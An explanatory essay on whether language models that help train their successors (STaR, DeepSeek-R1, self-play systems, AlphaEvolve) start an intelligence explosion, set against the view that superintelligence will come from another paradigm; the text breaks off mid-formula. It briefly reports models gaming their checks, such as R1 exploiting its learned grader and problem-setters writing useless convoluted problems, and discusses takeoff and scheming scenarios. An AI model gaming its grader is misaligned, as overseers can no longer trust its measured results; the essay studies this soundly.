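# Language models that help train their successors, and the view that they are a detour

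## The detour view and what would count against it

The companies that train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also use them to make the next ones. Models generate training data, speed up the small programs that run on AI chips, write most of the code at a leading laboratory and choose some of the experiments. Many people who work on AI safety think this is the start of a feedback loop in which each generation of models helps build a better one faster. A smaller group expects an even more abrupt jump to superhuman AI and doubts that language models will make it. They consider language models a detour, because they think the jump will start with a different kind of system that isn't directly descended from today's models. When a model is reported to have sped up its own training, the first group sees an early sign of the jump, while the second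 sees an improved tool.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text, most of which people wrote. At each position the training program looks up the token that really follows and computes a penalty, or loss:

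loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If a model gives the right token a probability of 20%, its loss is about 1.61; at 80%, the loss is 0.22. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the process repeats on more text. Nobody programs in grammar, French or arithmetic; the network learns whatever it does of each because it helps predict the next token.

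A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not dependably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces output, something scores it, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The scores may come from a second model that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer, or from an automatic check. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, and a verifier (a known answer, a test suite, a proof checker) marks each attempt right or wrong. Companies build artificial workplaces for this stage. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of firms whose environments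 teach models to navigate a web browser or to write financial models in Excel.

Much of the argument about detours depends on the difference between these stages. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what a person wrote, while training with a verifier rewards any attempt that passes, including one that no person would have thought of. "Trained by imitation" therefore describes the first stage better than the finished product. Some readers answer that the later stages are only additions to a machine that still predicts the next token. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this confuses levels, because a language model predicts tokens in the way that a human brain predicts sense data, and nobody concludes that brains do nothing else.

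### From Good's argument to "foom"

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and a fast takeoff is one that lasts days, weeks or months. The reasoning goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who asked in 1965 what would follow from a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could then design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. His argument doesn't establish how long each round takes or how much each machine improves on the last.

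According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made recursive self-improvement a central concern of alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves AI development and the improved AI then does so better, round after round. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on language models that accelerate their own progress, includes two of Yudkowsky's early formulations. In 2007 he defined a "seed AI" as one whose makers design it to understand and modify itself. In 2008 he wrote that recursion is what happens when people hand an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms".

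A language model cannot read its own weights as an engineer reads a program, and it seldom edits them. It works on data, code and experiments, and the benefit goes to a new model that a company trains some months later. Whether enough of these indirect improvements would add up to what Good and Yudkowsky described depends on how many of the steps still need people. The loop is closed only when no step needs a human to set the goal, supply the method or check the result. Der Spiegel (2026) made a similar distinction between models that improve only with outside input, such as training data, and future algorithms that could set their own goals and optimise themselves. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

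### Byrnes and the undiscovered algorithm

*Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the detour view. Byrnes, who works on the safety of a hypothetical "brain-like" AI, does not think language models lie on a smooth path to superintelligence, but reckons that more than 95% of the people in AI alignment, safety and governance do. Groups of people can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue on their own. Language models could not do this without people repeatedly stepping in, and Byrnes expects that they never will, no matter how developers extend them with images and video, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps). The essay does not defend this forecast, which Byrnes states as a belief that could be wrong.

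Byrnes argues that something much better has yet to be discovered. On this account, the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, copied across about a hundred million similar units and started from random settings. Its design has to fit in the genome, and the same design, unmodified, took people from the African savannah to farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, despite decades of research and billions of dollars. At least one powerful learning algorithm therefore remains undiscovered, and Byrnes suspects that it has a "simple(ish) core".

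Byrnes expects a sudden jump in ability because such a system would not learn by imitating text. Imitation gives a language model impressive abilities early but limits it to what people already know. The brain-like system would resemble AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would have to reach human understanding on its own, and for most of that time it would be worse than a language model at everything anyone would pay for. Once it could do intellectual work that language models cannot, it would be very close to superintelligence. Byrnes estimates the remaining research at perhaps 0–30 person-years, whereas crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. The gap would take between zero and two calendar years to cross, and the computing power needed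 might be a thousandth of what it took to train language models in 2022.

Recursive self-improvement has only a small part in this. Byrnes borrows a qualitative formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making AI better, and recalcitrance is how hard that improvement is to achieve. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff from language models assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI labour makes the effort rise even faster. Byrnes thinks that recalcitrance will be low once researchers have the right algorithm, so an ordinary amount of human effort will be enough. Self-improvement might then slightly shorten a period that is already short. Byrnes says he disagrees here with Yudkowsky, who has put much more weight on AI's skill at AI research. Byrnes argues that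 by the time an AI is that good at research, it already has the general competence that makes it dangerous.

An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Another of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which had stayed open despite its fame and a million-dollar prize until a proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. Byrnes's point still holds, since the answer went undiscovered for a long time despite strong incentives, but the example is now also evidence about who is likely to find the next one.

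The figure of 0–30 person-years has less support than the claim that a better algorithm exists. Byrnes argues that a gradual takeoff needs an unusual bottleneck, one that lets the new system do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and says he can't think of one. That is a fair challenge to people who expect a gradual takeoff, but it is weak support for a number, because the system does not exist and nobody has seen where it gets stuck.

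Byrnes expects the shift to disrupt safety research as well, because he thinks the new systems would be far more prone to scheming and deception than any language model. The classic arguments for AI catastrophe are about agents that model the world and pursue goals in it much as people do. Someone who denies that language models are such agents can accept every reassuring experiment on them and still expect catastrophe from the new systems.

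### Ruthenis and the missing judgement

Thane Ruthenis made a similar forecast in *A Bear Case* (2025), three months before Byrnes, based on where language models fail. People who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, but Ruthenis did not see this pattern in the models of early 2025. They seemed competent only at problems whose solutions were in the training data and at problems very close to those. When a model seemed to think well about something open-ended, Ruthenis suspected that the user was doing the thinking, by picking the good idea out of many and reading a sensible meaning into it. The user adds very little information this way, but it is the information that matters.

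Ruthenis granted that reinforcement learning would turn language models into reliable tools for fixed kinds of task. But he expected that it would not carry over to fields where answers are hard to check, and so would not start a runaway loop there. Any attempt at takeoff with language models would fail "well before takeoff". Then, probably in the 2030s, someone would find a different approach, and by default everyone would be dead within a year.

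Part of the case was that the models needed ever more elaborate scaffolds and more expensive training procedures. Ruthenis thought none of these would be necessary if the models had a seed of real generality to build on. Patel made a related point about the training environments. People do not rehearse every piece of software before they start a job, so a model that needs such rehearsal is not close to learning as people do. Patel has since moved to much shorter timelines, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026).

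Some parts of Ruthenis's forecast have held up better than others. Ruthenis wrote that software agents broke down once a codebase grew complex, but agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ruthenis also did not expect language models to solve mathematics, and wrote that if they did, the other predictions might fail too. AI has since settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But proofs are among the easiest kinds of intellectual work to check, so these results are weaker evidence about the fields in which Ruthenis expected the models to fail.

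It is also unclear what the forecast rules out, because Ruthenis allowed that the new approach might be only a slight tweak to the architecture of language models. If it were, the dangerous system would be developed directly from language models, and it would be odd to call them a detour. Byrnes takes a bigger risk of being wrong, because he predicts a very different learning algorithm.

### What Yudkowsky has written about language models

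Yudkowsky's texts do not support attributing the detour view to him, though the foom scenario is largely his. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues against one of the view's usual supports, the idea that a model that learns from human text must level off at human ability. One example is a hypothetical list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting the next entry has to factor the product, which is enormously harder for large primes. Similarly, scientists write down what they saw, but a model predicting their results section has to work out how the experiment went. People also spend hours polishing a passage that the model must predict on the fly. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, while noting that GPT-4, then the newest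 model, was still less intelligent than a human in many ways.

Yudkowsky's argument is about the task of prediction. Commenters on the post objected that a goal which keeps rewarding better prediction is little evidence of how far a particular network will get. One of them, who expects language models to be a dead end, still endorsed the argument. Byrnes and Yudkowsky can therefore both be right if the ceiling Byrnes describes comes from the learner. If Byrnes means that there is nothing more to learn from human text, Yudkowsky's example of prime numbers is a counterexample.

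In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a later page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer that "it isn't clear". They recall that critics used to call language models incapable of long chains of reasoning, and that researchers then found a way around this obstacle. They write about language models because that approach currently works, but say they are not sure it is the shortest path to superintelligence, and their warning applies to any path.

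### Three claims that travel together

Discussions of the detour view tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Language models will not themselves become the dangerous agents.
- The self-improvement that leads to superintelligence will start in another kind of system.
- Language models may still speed up the search for that other system.

Ruthenis holds that language models will remain tools and that no takeoff will begin with them. Byrnes agrees, but adds that the successor may not need self-improvement at all. Byrnes expects language models to help the search for a new paradigm about as much as PyTorch (a standard software library for AI research), arXiv or Google have. If they found the paradigm on their own, Byrnes is "not sure" it would matter, since the dangerous period begins afterwards. It would matter a good deal, though, for predicting when that period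 begins. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the leading laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms and would try them within months if scaling ever failed. Progress in language models might then predict AI progress fairly well, even if another paradigm replaces them.

A language model that contributes to its own successor counts against the claim that self-improvement will start elsewhere. If language models formed a closed loop, in which each one produced a stronger successor, that claim would be false. The loop would also count, less directly, against the claim about dangerous agents, because running a research programme for months without supervision is close to the sort of project that Byrnes says language models cannot carry out. A model that managed it would have shown much of the missing ability. But the models in the loop might improve only at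 tasks a verifier can mark and stay poor at everything else. That would refute the claim about where self-improvement starts but leave the claim about agents open.

Such evidence cannot refute the idea that language models will speed up the search for something else, and better research tools make that idea more likely to be true. A defender of the detour view can therefore retreat to this claim after almost any result, but must then give up the comfort of expecting a long wait. The detour view would gain support if years of heavy effort produced only small gains, or produced gains only where people had already framed the problem and built a way to check the answer.

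### Five questions for any case of self-improvement

1. Which input to AI development did the model improve? The inputs include training data, verifiers, the code that runs the training, research compute (the computing power that goes to experiments) and human judgement about what to try next. Progress in one of them leaves the others to set the pace.

2. How large is the gain for the whole process? Suppose that a kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation on an AI chip, takes up a fifth of the time of a training run. If a model doubles the kernel's speed, the run gets 10% shorter. If the kernel took no time at all, the run would still need four fifths of what it needed before. People are subject to the same arithmetic. AI may double what a researcher gets done, which is the researcher uplift, while capabilities advance much less than twice as fast, because the experiments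 still wait for chips.

3. Who set the goal? Ruthenis looked into one report of an AI innovation and found that the scientists had chosen a problem on which they already knew there was an easy gain to be had. Ruthenis put that choice at about 90% of the work.

4. What checked the result? A timer or a proof checker can pass judgement thousands of times a day, and a loop that relies on one can run without people. Where an expert has to read the output, the loop runs at the expert's speed. Cheap checks have their own weakness, which is that a model may learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. In another case that Ruthenis examined, most of the reported improvement turned out to be of this kind.

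5. Does the improved model improve the next one more? Programmers have for decades used compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions for a machine, to compile the next version of the same compiler. The new version may well run faster. It is no better at thinking of improvements to compilers, and so nothing explodes. Recursion in Good's sense requires that the second model contribute more to the third than the first contributed to the second, or at least that the contributions not dwindle from round to round.

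## Training on reasoning the model wrote itself

Language models have contributed to training data for longer than to any other input to AI development. Models learn reasoning poorly from internet text because people usually publish a tidy derivation and leave out the false starts. Developers can pay people to write out full solutions, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to collect many attempts from the model, discard those that fail an automatic check, and train the model on the rest.

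### STaR and the basic loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built this loop in a simple form. They needed a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. Each round had four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and then writes out reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program throws away the attempts whose answer differs from the known one.
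3. Where the model failed, the program shows it the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. If the new attempt reaches the answer, the program stores it without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything that survived, and the result starts the next round.

The third step provides hints because a question the model never gets right contributes nothing to training. Without hints, the model stops improving once it can't solve any new questions. The fourth step always starts from the original weights, so only the better set of solutions carries over from one round to the next.

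The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when given only worked examples and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. STaR raised this to 72.5%, almost level with a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times its size. One round of STaR raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. STaR did much less well on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, where accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7% over more than forty rounds.

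The loop requires a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, was not capable enough to start it, even on arithmetic. The loop also checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning can get through. A random guess on a question with five options is right one time in five, and when the guess is right, the model trains on whatever bad reasoning came before it. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect extra right answers, they also collected more bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

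### DeepSeek-R1 and learning from failed attempts

STaR discards the model's wrong attempts. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses them too, by making them less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, to produce R1-Zero. DeepSeek did not first fine-tune the model on examples of good reasoning.

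For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. Fixed rules compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the program against a set of tests, and gave a further reward for the right layout. DeepSeek then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right answer therefore scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and a wrong one (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, within a limit on how much one step can change the model. A right answer scores higher when right answers are rarer, so a single one among 16 attempts scores about +3.87. If all the attempts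 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Nobody had shown the model how to check its work during this stage, but it had probably seen this done in pretraining, since DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a control, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before the first reasoning models. It reached 22.3% on the same test, against 7.9% for the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions.

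R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To turn this work into a usable product, called R1, DeepSeek had people and another model rewrite several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, then fine-tuned on the result. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each of a large set of questions and kept the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning samples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 more samples on writing, translation, factual questions and the like. It then fine-tuned on all 800,000 and ran reinforcement learning once more.

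| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the first rewritten solutions | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 65.9 |

The full training sequence raised the competition mathematics score two points above R1-Zero's. Programming and the general quality of the answers improved more. But training the model on its own solutions did not produce a second gain comparable to the first.

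Training on the same 800,000 samples improved weaker models far more. Training a small model on a stronger one's output is called distillation. DeepSeek's distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, while a model of the same size that went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on its own attempts scored 47.0%. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score. Distillation spreads an ability using little compute, but an intelligence explosion needs models that can help train models stronger than themselves. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes that further advances may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

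A language model also helped build the verifier. DeepSeek had collected 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek used known correct solutions to remove faulty tests, and kept the tests that caught incorrect solutions.

### Models that set or mark their own work

In both STaR and R1, people supplied the questions and the answer key. Developers had meanwhile begun to replace human graders on tasks without an answer key. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model judges answers by a short list of written principles, and its judgements replace human labels for harmful content. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B grade its own answers and trained it to prefer the ones it had graded higher. Over three rounds, both its answers and its grading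 improved, and it scored higher than Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

That leaderboard uses another language model to pick the better answer, so it may favour the same answers as the marker. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods did badly in mathematics. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), gives the general reason that a model's marks are only as good as its ability to judge.

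*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses no human-written tasks but keeps an outside check, a code executor. One model both proposes and solves the tasks. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input. The executor runs the program, records the output, and rejects programs that fail to run, are unsafe or give varying results. As solver, the model must predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples of what it does. The executor can check every answer, so there is no obvious limit to the supply of exercises with checkable answers.

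R-Zero, another system from 2025, splits the two parts between separate copies of a model, the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger earns a reward for questions that the Solver answers inconsistently over repeated attempts, since inconsistency suggests that a question is at the edge of the Solver's ability. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero's gains levelled off after a few rounds.

SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), lets a model write its own training examples and choose settings for the update, such as the step size. Researchers apply each of these "self-edits" and reinforce the ones that leave the model able to solve a test puzzle. After this training, 72.5% of the model's self-edits worked, compared with 20% before it, and the model had no successes without an update. The test was small, with five self-edits for each of eight held-out puzzles (29 successes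 out of 40), and the researchers had picked puzzles that they knew the model could solve after a good update. As *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes, the rule that turns a self-edit into new weights stays fixed, unlike in work where agents redesign training code.

Later experiments levelled off as R-Zero did. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports six rounds on a model with 4 billion weights, in which the average score on four tests rose for three rounds and then flattened. The method trains the model to match a fixed set of demonstrations, so one would expect a ceiling. *Tool-R0* (2026), which starts from no data, found that weaker models stalled within a few rounds, while stronger ones improved more slowly but for longer.

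*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) blames the problem-setter, which most of these systems reward according to how often the solver succeeds. Over time, the problem-setter learns to write needlessly convoluted problems that have the right failure rate but teach the solver nothing. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to fix this by rewarding a problem when training on it would push the solver's weights in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. In its programming experiments, though, the reference problems and their solutions come from outside, which brings back some of the human guidance that self-set problems were supposed to replace.

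AlphaZero, Byrnes's model for the successor paradigm, had a steady supply of problems of the right difficulty, because in Go or chess an opponent of equal strength provides them, and the rules decide who won. Mathematics and programming also have ways to check a language model's answers, but no equally dependable source of problems. DeepSeek also tried tree search, which AlphaZero's relative AlphaGo used, but gave it up. There are vastly more ways to continue a text than a game, and DeepSeek could not train a model to judge half-finished solutions well enough.

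### New ability, or the old ability made reliable

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate from 2% to 80%, the model appears to have gained a new ability when it is tested with one attempt per problem, but testing it with 128 attempts shows that it had most of that ability before the training.

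Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this second kind of test on open models with up to 32 billion weights. They measured success within k attempts (pass@k) before and after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. On a mathematics set called Minerva, the largest base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. One training run made the model more dependable on a narrower range of problems, raising its accuracy on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowering the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts.

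A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach correct answers by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model could solve. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. Luck hardly matters in programming, because a guess will not pass a full set of tests. They had less evidence for the further claim that the base model was already likely to write all of the trained model's solutions, since that analysis covered only two AIME problems.

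They also found that a distilled model beats its base model however many attempts both are given. The small model was evidently capable of better reasoning, which reinforcement learning had not produced but a stronger teacher could supply.

Several later papers argue that the limit comes from how people usually run this training. Under *DeepSeek-R1*'s formula, a group of attempts that all fail gives no signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training therefore learns nothing from the problems that most require new reasoning, and proposes to reach them through easier problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL, an experiment with prolonged training, extended a model's range on letter puzzles where the base model did poorly. It also built its own families of artificial problems that call for unfamiliar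 strategies, and after training in stages, the model solved one family completely.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason why greater reliability can amount to new ability. Training can improve the steps of a long solution that the model already sometimes gets right. If a problem takes ten independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. At 95% a step, it succeeds 60% of the time. The model now usually solves a problem it almost never solved before, although no single step is new.

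The newest evidence partly supports both positions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model failed before training and solved afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught the model to lay out its work in a helpful format, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

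Yue and colleagues are probably right about short training runs on standard problem sets, but their critics have shown that the finding doesn't hold for all reinforcement learning. Both sides agree that the model has to succeed sometimes by chance before it can learn from its successes. To solve a problem far beyond its current ability, it needs a series of intermediate problems, and so far people have usually arranged that series or designed the procedure that arranges it.

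In any case, the difference between one success in 256 and three in four matters a great deal for AI research, because a researcher who cannot check the answers cannot use a batch in which only one of 256 is right.

### Why filtered self-training does not ruin the model

A model that trains on its own unfiltered output gets worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The main cause is that every generation learns from a finite sample. If a fact appears in one document in a thousand, a sample of a thousand documents has a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, the next model never learns the fact and cannot pass it on. Imperfect training and limits on what a network can represent add further errors. Rare content disappears first, and later the output shrinks towards a few common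 patterns.

To test this, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small language model, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about translation into more than a hundred languages. When the researchers mixed a random tenth of the original text into each generation, the damage was minor.

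Those models trained on everything their predecessors wrote. STaR and R1 discard the failures, and in *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) worked out why that changes the result. They trained a small network to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix, and had it produce 50 candidate answers for each matrix. For 60.4% of the matrices, at least one candidate was correct to within 1%. The candidate the network rated most probable was correct for only 19.2%. The network often produced a correct answer but often failed to pick it out.

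A verifier can, even if it makes mistakes. Let φ be the chance that it keeps a right answer and ψ the chance that it lets a wrong one through. For an idealised task with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that the next model becomes perfectly accurate as long as the generator's error rate stays below

p* = 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the opposite of the truth above it. With φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.3 the threshold is 0.75, so the generator may be wrong almost three times in four. At exactly that rate, as many wrong answers as right ones get past the verifier. With no filter the threshold is 0.5. A verifier also need not be the stronger model. When the task was to summarise news, Llama 3 was worse at selecting Llama 2's best summaries than Llama 2 itself.

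The filter keeps wrong answers from accumulating, but it doesn't bring back rare good ones. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured resembles the early stage of collapse, because unusual routes to a right answer disappear as training favours the common ones. Rewarding only the final answer is also not enough to ensure that the written steps support that answer or that the model depends on them, according to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

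### The five questions

This method mainly improves training data, though it also helps verifiers somewhat. The 800,000 samples used to train R1 total about 4.3 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain its base model. People would have needed years to write them. The gains on mathematics and programming tests are large, but these experiments did not measure how much sooner the next model arrives.

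People set the goals. They assembled R1's questions, and even in *Absolute Zero* they chose programming as the subject, defined the three kinds of exercise and designed the rewards. But once the answer key or code executor exists, checking answers needs hardly any human attention, so the loop of attempting and checking can run millions of times on its own.

That speed does not extend to tasks without a reliable check. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek had to grade answers with a learned model of human preferences. It used this grader only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer training with it taught R1 to exploit the grader's weaknesses. DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it was hard to determine whether they were correct.

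The evidence is mixed on whether gains in one round lead to further gains in the next. Each round starts with a model that writes better solutions than the previous one, which is a kind of recursion, but the improvements usually shrink within a few rounds. Stronger starting models benefit more from the method. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights made no meaningful progress on AIME, and only larger models improved substantially. Training on self-written reasoning therefore seems to amplify advances in pretraining, and there is little sign so far that it can replace them.

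### What is left of the claim that the models only imitate

One argument for the detour view is that a system trained on human text can learn only what people already know. This does not describe the second stage of R1-Zero's training, in which the reward never compared the model's reasoning with anything a person had written. DeepSeek left out human-written examples of reasoning because it suspected they would limit the model.

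Byrnes had already taken this sort of training into account and still expected language models to fall short, so R1-Zero does not refute the forecast. But the forecast now needs more support than the word "imitation". The findings of Yue and colleagues provide one possible argument. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model happens to try, and what it tries at first comes from pretraining on human text. On this account, imitation determines where the search begins and, in short runs, largely determines where it ends. The experiments with long and staged training suggest that the search can go further. Byrnes's argument about continual learning is separate, because it concerns what a system learns after its training is over.

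The model also still depends on a verifier that it did not make, which limits the subjects in which the method works. This dependence is not evidence of imitation, since AlphaZero depended on the rules of Go in the same way. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will surpass people wherever a verifier can judge the result, and calls the remaining tasks an open challenge. Ruthenis made almost the same distinction. Much of AI research is hard to verify, because the value of an experiment may become clear only months later, if at all.

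## AlphaEvolve and the speed of Gemini's training

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to rewrite a computer program repeatedly while an automatic test scores each version. Unlike STaR and R1, which used a model's successful attempts to change its weights, AlphaEvolve puts them into the model's next prompts and leaves the weights unchanged, so only the program improves. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the code that trains Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

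### How the search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, however crude, and marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The engineer also writes a scoring function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers to maximise.
2. The system draws a program from its database, along with a few other good ones, and builds a prompt from their code, their scores and any background material the engineer has provided.
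3. A Gemini model replies with edits. Each edit names a piece of existing code and gives the new code that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edits and scores the result. Easy tests come first, so that broken programs waste little time.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, and the loop returns to the second step.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve got most of its ideas from a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and occasional better ones from the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro. If its database kept only the highest-scoring programs, they would soon all be variants of one idea. AlphaEvolve therefore uses two methods from older evolutionary algorithms. It lets separate populations develop side by side, and it keeps the best program of each of several kinds. The kinds may differ in length or complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*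 (2026).

Novikov and colleagues tested how much the evolution contributes. On two mathematical problems, a version that showed the model the same starting program every time did clearly worse than the full system. Yue and colleagues had given their models hundreds of independent attempts at each problem. AlphaEvolve's attempts build on one another, so it can reach programs that a model would be very unlikely to write in a single attempt. The program behind its best-known mathematical result took 15 successive changes.

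### What people supplied

People chose the problem, wrote the scoring function and decided whether to use the result. Novikov said in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that the team looks for critical components where a speed-up would have the most impact. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator in mathematics too.

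Setting up a problem can take much longer than the search. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that most of the mathematical experiments took a few hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used the system, found that they worked for many months to discover the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. It may well take hours to write a first version of the problem and months to arrive at the right one. Kernels are easier to set up than most problems because the main thing to score is the running time.

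### From a 23% faster kernel to a 1% shorter run

An AI chip can hold only a small part of a large matrix in its fastest memory. A matrix-multiplication kernel therefore cuts the matrices into tiles and works through them a few at a time. If the tiles are too small, the chip spends too long moving data, and if they are too large, they don't fit. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip and the operations around the kernel. Engineers can search for the best size every time a shape changes, which interrupts the researchers' work, or write a heuristic, a rule that picks a reasonable size for any shape.

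AlphaEvolve rewrote a heuristic that Google's experts had designed, and each version was scored by the kernel's measured running time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, gave half to the search and kept the other half to test the result. The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average. Google put it into production, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

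Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, explains why the second number is so much smaller. Let f be the share of the total time that one part of a program takes, and let s be the factor by which that part becomes faster. Then

share of total time saved = f × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

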